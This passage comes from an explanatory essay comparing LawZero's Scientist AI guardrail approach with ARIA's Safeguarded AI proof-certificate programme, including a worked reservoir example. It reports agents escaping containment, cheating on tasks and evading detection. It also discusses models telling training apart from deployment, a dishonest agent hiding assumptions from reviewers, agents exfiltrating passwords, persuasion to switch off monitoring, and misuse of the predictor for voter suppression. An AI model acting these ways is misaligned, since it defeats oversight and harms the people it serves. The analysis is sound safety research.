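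The argument depends on whether C and R are really that small, and the authors accept that nobody can compute either in practice. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors. Rewarding the Predictor for pleasing users, for example, would select for flattery. Without such a reward, training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

They argue that R is small because serious harm takes many mistakes that fit together. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually damages 100 users by giving each of them 100 dangerous replies, and its guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000. If the guardrail had a 1% chance of misjudging each reply, independently of the others, the chance of misjudging them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

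The result of that calculation depends almost entirely on the mistakes being independent, which the theorem doesn't assume, according to the paper. A single error could produce all those mistakes. Suppose 1% of the predictors in a band wrongly classify encouraging lonely people to depend on a chatbot as harmless. They might approve all 10,000 replies, so R would be about 1 in 100, even if none of them had a hidden goal. An appendix to the paper acknowledges that such predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors fall in directions that training barely penalises. This is the weakest part of the argument, because neural networks often make related mistakes.

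One proposed test of the claim that R is small is to have red teams look for dangerous predictors among those with similar training losses. Finding many would show that the claim is wrong, but finding none would do little to confirm it.

The paper also includes a simpler result for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, and its guardrail becomes as good as one based on that posterior. Even then, if each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of harm by 1%, together they could multiply the odds by about 21,000. Developers would therefore need a total risk budget, which the paper leaves for later work.

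### What LawZero has built so far

The 2026 paper sets out requirements for contextualisation but no finished algorithm, and leaves experiments on its main assumptions to future work. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. In early December, LawZero's home page still described the system as under development.

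LawZero also promises on that page that Scientist AI will work without hidden goals, "eliminating the risks caused by misalignment". This claim is much stronger than the theorem, which gives a small probability under assumptions that nobody has tested yet. LawZero was more careful in its July press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which calls the argument a formal case and "not an absolute guarantee".

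LawZero has published experiments on existing language models. In one, Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed a model's internal signals while it read a particular sentence. They either switched some signals off, as developers sometimes do during training, or added random noise, as developers sometimes do when running a finished model. Then they asked the model which sentence it was reading when they disturbed its signals, or which kind of disturbance they had used.

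The researchers tested Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. All of them could easily find the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to tell the two disturbances apart. One Qwen model could tell them apart to some extent without examples, and did worse when the researchers swapped the labels. A model might therefore be able to notice that it is in training and behave differently. This is a good reason to distrust tests of behaviour, but it is not evidence about whether Scientist AI would work.

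The acknowledgements in the 2026 paper list ARIA alongside LawZero's known donors as a source of support, but do not specify what the support was or whether it came from Safeguarded AI.

### The plans side by side

| | LawZero | Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the world model comes from | A neural network learns it from a fixed dataset. | People and AI agents write it in a formal language, and people audit it. |
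| How uncertainty is represented | One posterior over all the theories | Probabilities where there is a basis for them, and sets of possibilities where there isn't |
| How harm is stated | As an event described in ordinary language | As a formal statement, often a limit on risk compared with doing nothing |
| Evidence that an action is safe | An estimate | A proof certificate |
| What it can be used on | Almost any statement that is true or false | Particular systems, starting with software |
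| Role of frontier AI | Something to guard against | The main workforce, whose output a program checks |
| State in late 2026 | Theory published, Predictor in development | Cybersecurity projects funded, common language and database in development |

### A certificate for a reservoir

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the rows on uncertainty and evidence. ARIA's second thesis lists several kinds of certificate, including one that assigns a score to every state a system can be in.

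After a storm, a reservoir is three steps above its safe level, and it overflows at ten. Each hour it rises one step with probability 1/3 or falls one step with probability 2/3. Engineers want to know the chance that it overflows before it returns to the safe level. An AI suggests giving the reservoir a score of 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ when it is n steps above the safe level. The score is 1/128 now and would be 1 at overflow.

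Each hour the score either doubles or halves, and on average it stays the same:

1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1

A score that starts at 1/128 and doesn't rise on average has at most a 1 in 128 chance of reaching 1. The risk of overflow is therefore at most 0.8%, and the exact figure is about 0.7%. Bengio's group used the same reasoning in 2024 with a share price. The checking program needs only simple arithmetic.

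Suppose the engineers know only that the chance of a rise is at most 1/3. The score then stays the same or falls on average, so the certificate still holds. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian, and Ammann wants ARIA's modelling language to handle both Knightian and Bayesian uncertainty.

LawZero's Predictor would instead weight each possibility by how likely it is. If it gave 1/3 and 1/4 equal weight, it would put the risk of overflow at about 0.4%. This estimate is better for somebody who has to compare many reservoirs and can trust the weights. ARIA's figure is better for somebody who can't trust the weights, or who faces an opponent able to choose the worst case.

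If debris has blocked the outlet and the chance of a rise is really 1/2, the risk is 30% and neither figure is right. The Predictor might have given some weight to a blockage, particularly if it had read about earlier ones. ARIA's plan includes monitoring for signs that a model is wrong, but this takes time. Even if the engineers' model were right, there would be about an 8% chance of the water rising in at least six of ten hours. Six rises would therefore suggest that the model is wrong without proving it, and by then the reservoir might be close to overflowing.

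A different problem arises when a forecast can make itself true. If a trusted system gives a bank a 5% chance of failing, that may be right because depositors stay calm, but a forecast of 90% may also be right because they would withdraw their money. LawZero's Predictor would estimate what happens after each announcement, and the Scaffold would choose which to make by a published rule, perhaps taking the less harmful one. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) addresses the same problem and describes its approach as complementary to LawZero's. This problem calls for sets of answers because the forecast changes the result, whereas the sets in ARIA's models represent what the engineers don't know.

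### Two ways to write down a harm

Both plans compare an action with doing nothing. They differ in who has to make the words precise.

LawZero's designers can describe a harm in ordinary language, and the Predictor takes the possible meanings into account. One example in the paper is the system meaningfully reducing people's ability to inspect it or shut it down, for instance by persuading its operators to turn off monitoring. Persuasion would be very hard to model formally. The Predictor could at least give an estimate, but the only basis for it would be a large, opaque network.

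ARIA's specifications are statements in logic about how events unfold over time, such as "within 30 minutes of a line failure, the voltage never drops below this level". Anyone who knows the language can check what such a statement allows. ARIA wants the people affected to help choose the specification, while LawZero leaves the choice to the designers. Bengio and colleagues call describing harm very difficult. They think a description that could withstand a powerful AI trying to get around it would arguably solve the whole alignment problem.

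LawZero argues that its description of harm can be less perfect because it affects only the guardrail and is never a training objective for the Predictor. This is an advantage while the Predictor works alone, but if it guards a capable agent, that agent will have a reason to look for harmful actions that the description doesn't cover.

### How far to trust frontier AI

Bengio founded LawZero because he doubted that it was wise to keep making AI systems more agentic "while we do not understand their potentially catastrophic consequences", as he wrote in his founding post. He has since become more worried. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, he described recent incidents in which agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. He told AFP the same month that autonomous agents were the central threat (*'We're losing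 control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

ARIA has moved the other way. In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning area because he expected commercial models to acquire the necessary skills. By May 2026, Ammann was planning for "fleets of AI agents" that would write programs, models and proofs far faster than people could. She wrote that the approach was based on the assumption that people could get a great deal of help from agents without trusting them blindly.

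Checking works well for proofs, because the checker rejects false ones, but it doesn't guard against anything else an agent might do. For example, one of a fleet of agents verifying a water company's firewall could write a correct proof and also copy the company's passwords. The agents therefore need containment as well as checks on their output, and one of ARIA's new projects is about containment.

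People also have to trust the agents more when the agents help write models and specifications. ARIA's software is supposed to point reviewers to the assumptions that need their judgement. If the same agents choose what reviewers see, a dishonest agent could leave out an important assumption.

Ammann lists this dependence among the programme's open questions. She wrote that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and that ARIA is watching whether it should assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". The programme ends in 2027, so she was evidently thinking about the people who will use its tools afterwards.

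ARIA's bet seems partly reasonable to me, because its benefits would last even if future agents turned out to be uncontrollable. A firewall that agents verified in 2026 would still be verified in 2029, at least against the attacks its specification covers. But the programme has no plan of its own for dealing with an agent that nobody can steer.

LawZero also expects people to keep using frontier agents. In LawZero's July release, Iulian Serban, who directs its research and development, called Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring them. A frontier agent would propose actions, and the Predictor would block the harmful ones. ARIA's checker is a small program that people can read in full, but LawZero's is a neural network that has to recognise harm in the plans of an AI that may be cleverer than it is.

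### Could a predictor become an agent?

Somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent without changing the network. A campaigner could write a thousand messages, ask the Predictor how likely each is to keep a particular voter at home, and send the most effective one. If a program repeats this for every voter, the program and the Predictor together pursue a goal. This could harm voters even though the Predictor itself has no preference about the election.

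Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees do not stop people from using the Predictor in this way. They reply that the goal would then be in ordinary code, where people could find it, and that the guardrail should withhold harmful answers. That is a good answer when LawZero controls the code, but it fails if somebody steals the network and removes the guardrail. The theorem covers neither misuse nor the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. LawZero says it is now researching such agents itself, so the part of its plan without a safety argument is becoming more important.

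Critics also worry that the network might hold information it doesn't report. LawZero replies that the Explainer must state its reasons in words, and the Predictor must then give every step a probability consistent with the rest. A false conclusion would need a false step somewhere, which training penalises. LawZero admits that this solves only part of the problem, since a network may hold information that it can't put into words. It argues that the network would still have to mislead the guardrail repeatedly to do serious harm, but this again depends on whether such errors are as rare as LawZero thinks.

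A completely honest predictor can also be wrong. The theorem compares the Predictor with the posterior, and the posterior may underestimate a danger that rarely appears in the data. LawZero adds that the Predictor has no morals, so it can estimate whether an action breaks a moral rule but has no preference about whether anyone follows it. LawZero considers this an advantage, because a system with no preferences has no incentive to distort its answers. All the caution therefore has to come from the guardrail and the people who set its limits.

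### Can ARIA's proofs cover more of the world?

The corresponding objection to Safeguarded AI, which critics have made since 2024, is that its proofs cover too little of the world.

Ammann plans to expand in stages. ARIA begins with software, where a model can be exact, and hopes to move on to concurrent programs, then processors, and then physical systems such as power grids and medical devices. The models will have to represent more uncertainty at later stages, moving from fixed rules to probabilities and then to ranges of probabilities. She wrote that ARIA might open another call for applications in 2027 if progress is fast enough. Some of the systems she hopes to reach may need only certified advice, such as a supply chain plan with a proof that, according to the model, it stays within agreed limits.

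This order is sensible, but success at one stage is weak evidence that the next will succeed. The programme has about a year left and is still mostly on the first stage. Her thesis also raises the more ordinary problem that a proof is useful only if people are willing to act on it. A regulator has to be sure that a certificate covers the software a company runs and not a slightly different version.

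### Where the plans conflict

Most of these differences are about scope. A water company could use ARIA's tools to prove that its firewall blocks forged commands, and a Scientist AI to estimate how likely an employee is to be tricked into approving one. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly describes Scientist AI and checks on the whole system as complementary. In its example, an AI agent proposes a software patch. The Predictor can forecast the patch's effects, while independent verification and operating controls provide further protection.

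The plans are also compatible at the level of data, because LawZero accepts proven statements as facts and could train the Predictor directly on theorems that ARIA's tools have checked. Each theorem would have to include its conditions, since proving that the risk of overflow is below 1% in a model does not prove that the reservoir is safe. Proofs and estimates do not conflict either, because a cautious operator can require both before acting.

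The two plans conflict more seriously over how to train AI. Dalrymple hoped that companies would use ARIA's tools to reward their models for writing programs that pass a proof checker. This would train AI to achieve results, which Bengio believes can produce goals nobody intended. ARIA's tools could therefore make software safer while making the agents that write it more capable and more goal-directed. Neither side has published an estimate of which effect would be larger.

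They also differ over how to deal with frontier AI companies. ARIA's plan works better as commercial models improve, and ARIA is willing to use them. On 8 October 2026, Bengio published an open letter to AI researchers in the newsletter Transformer, titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". A researcher who follows his advice could still work on ARIA's proof tools. But if enough researchers left to slow the companies down, ARIA would have to wait longer for the agents its plan relies on.
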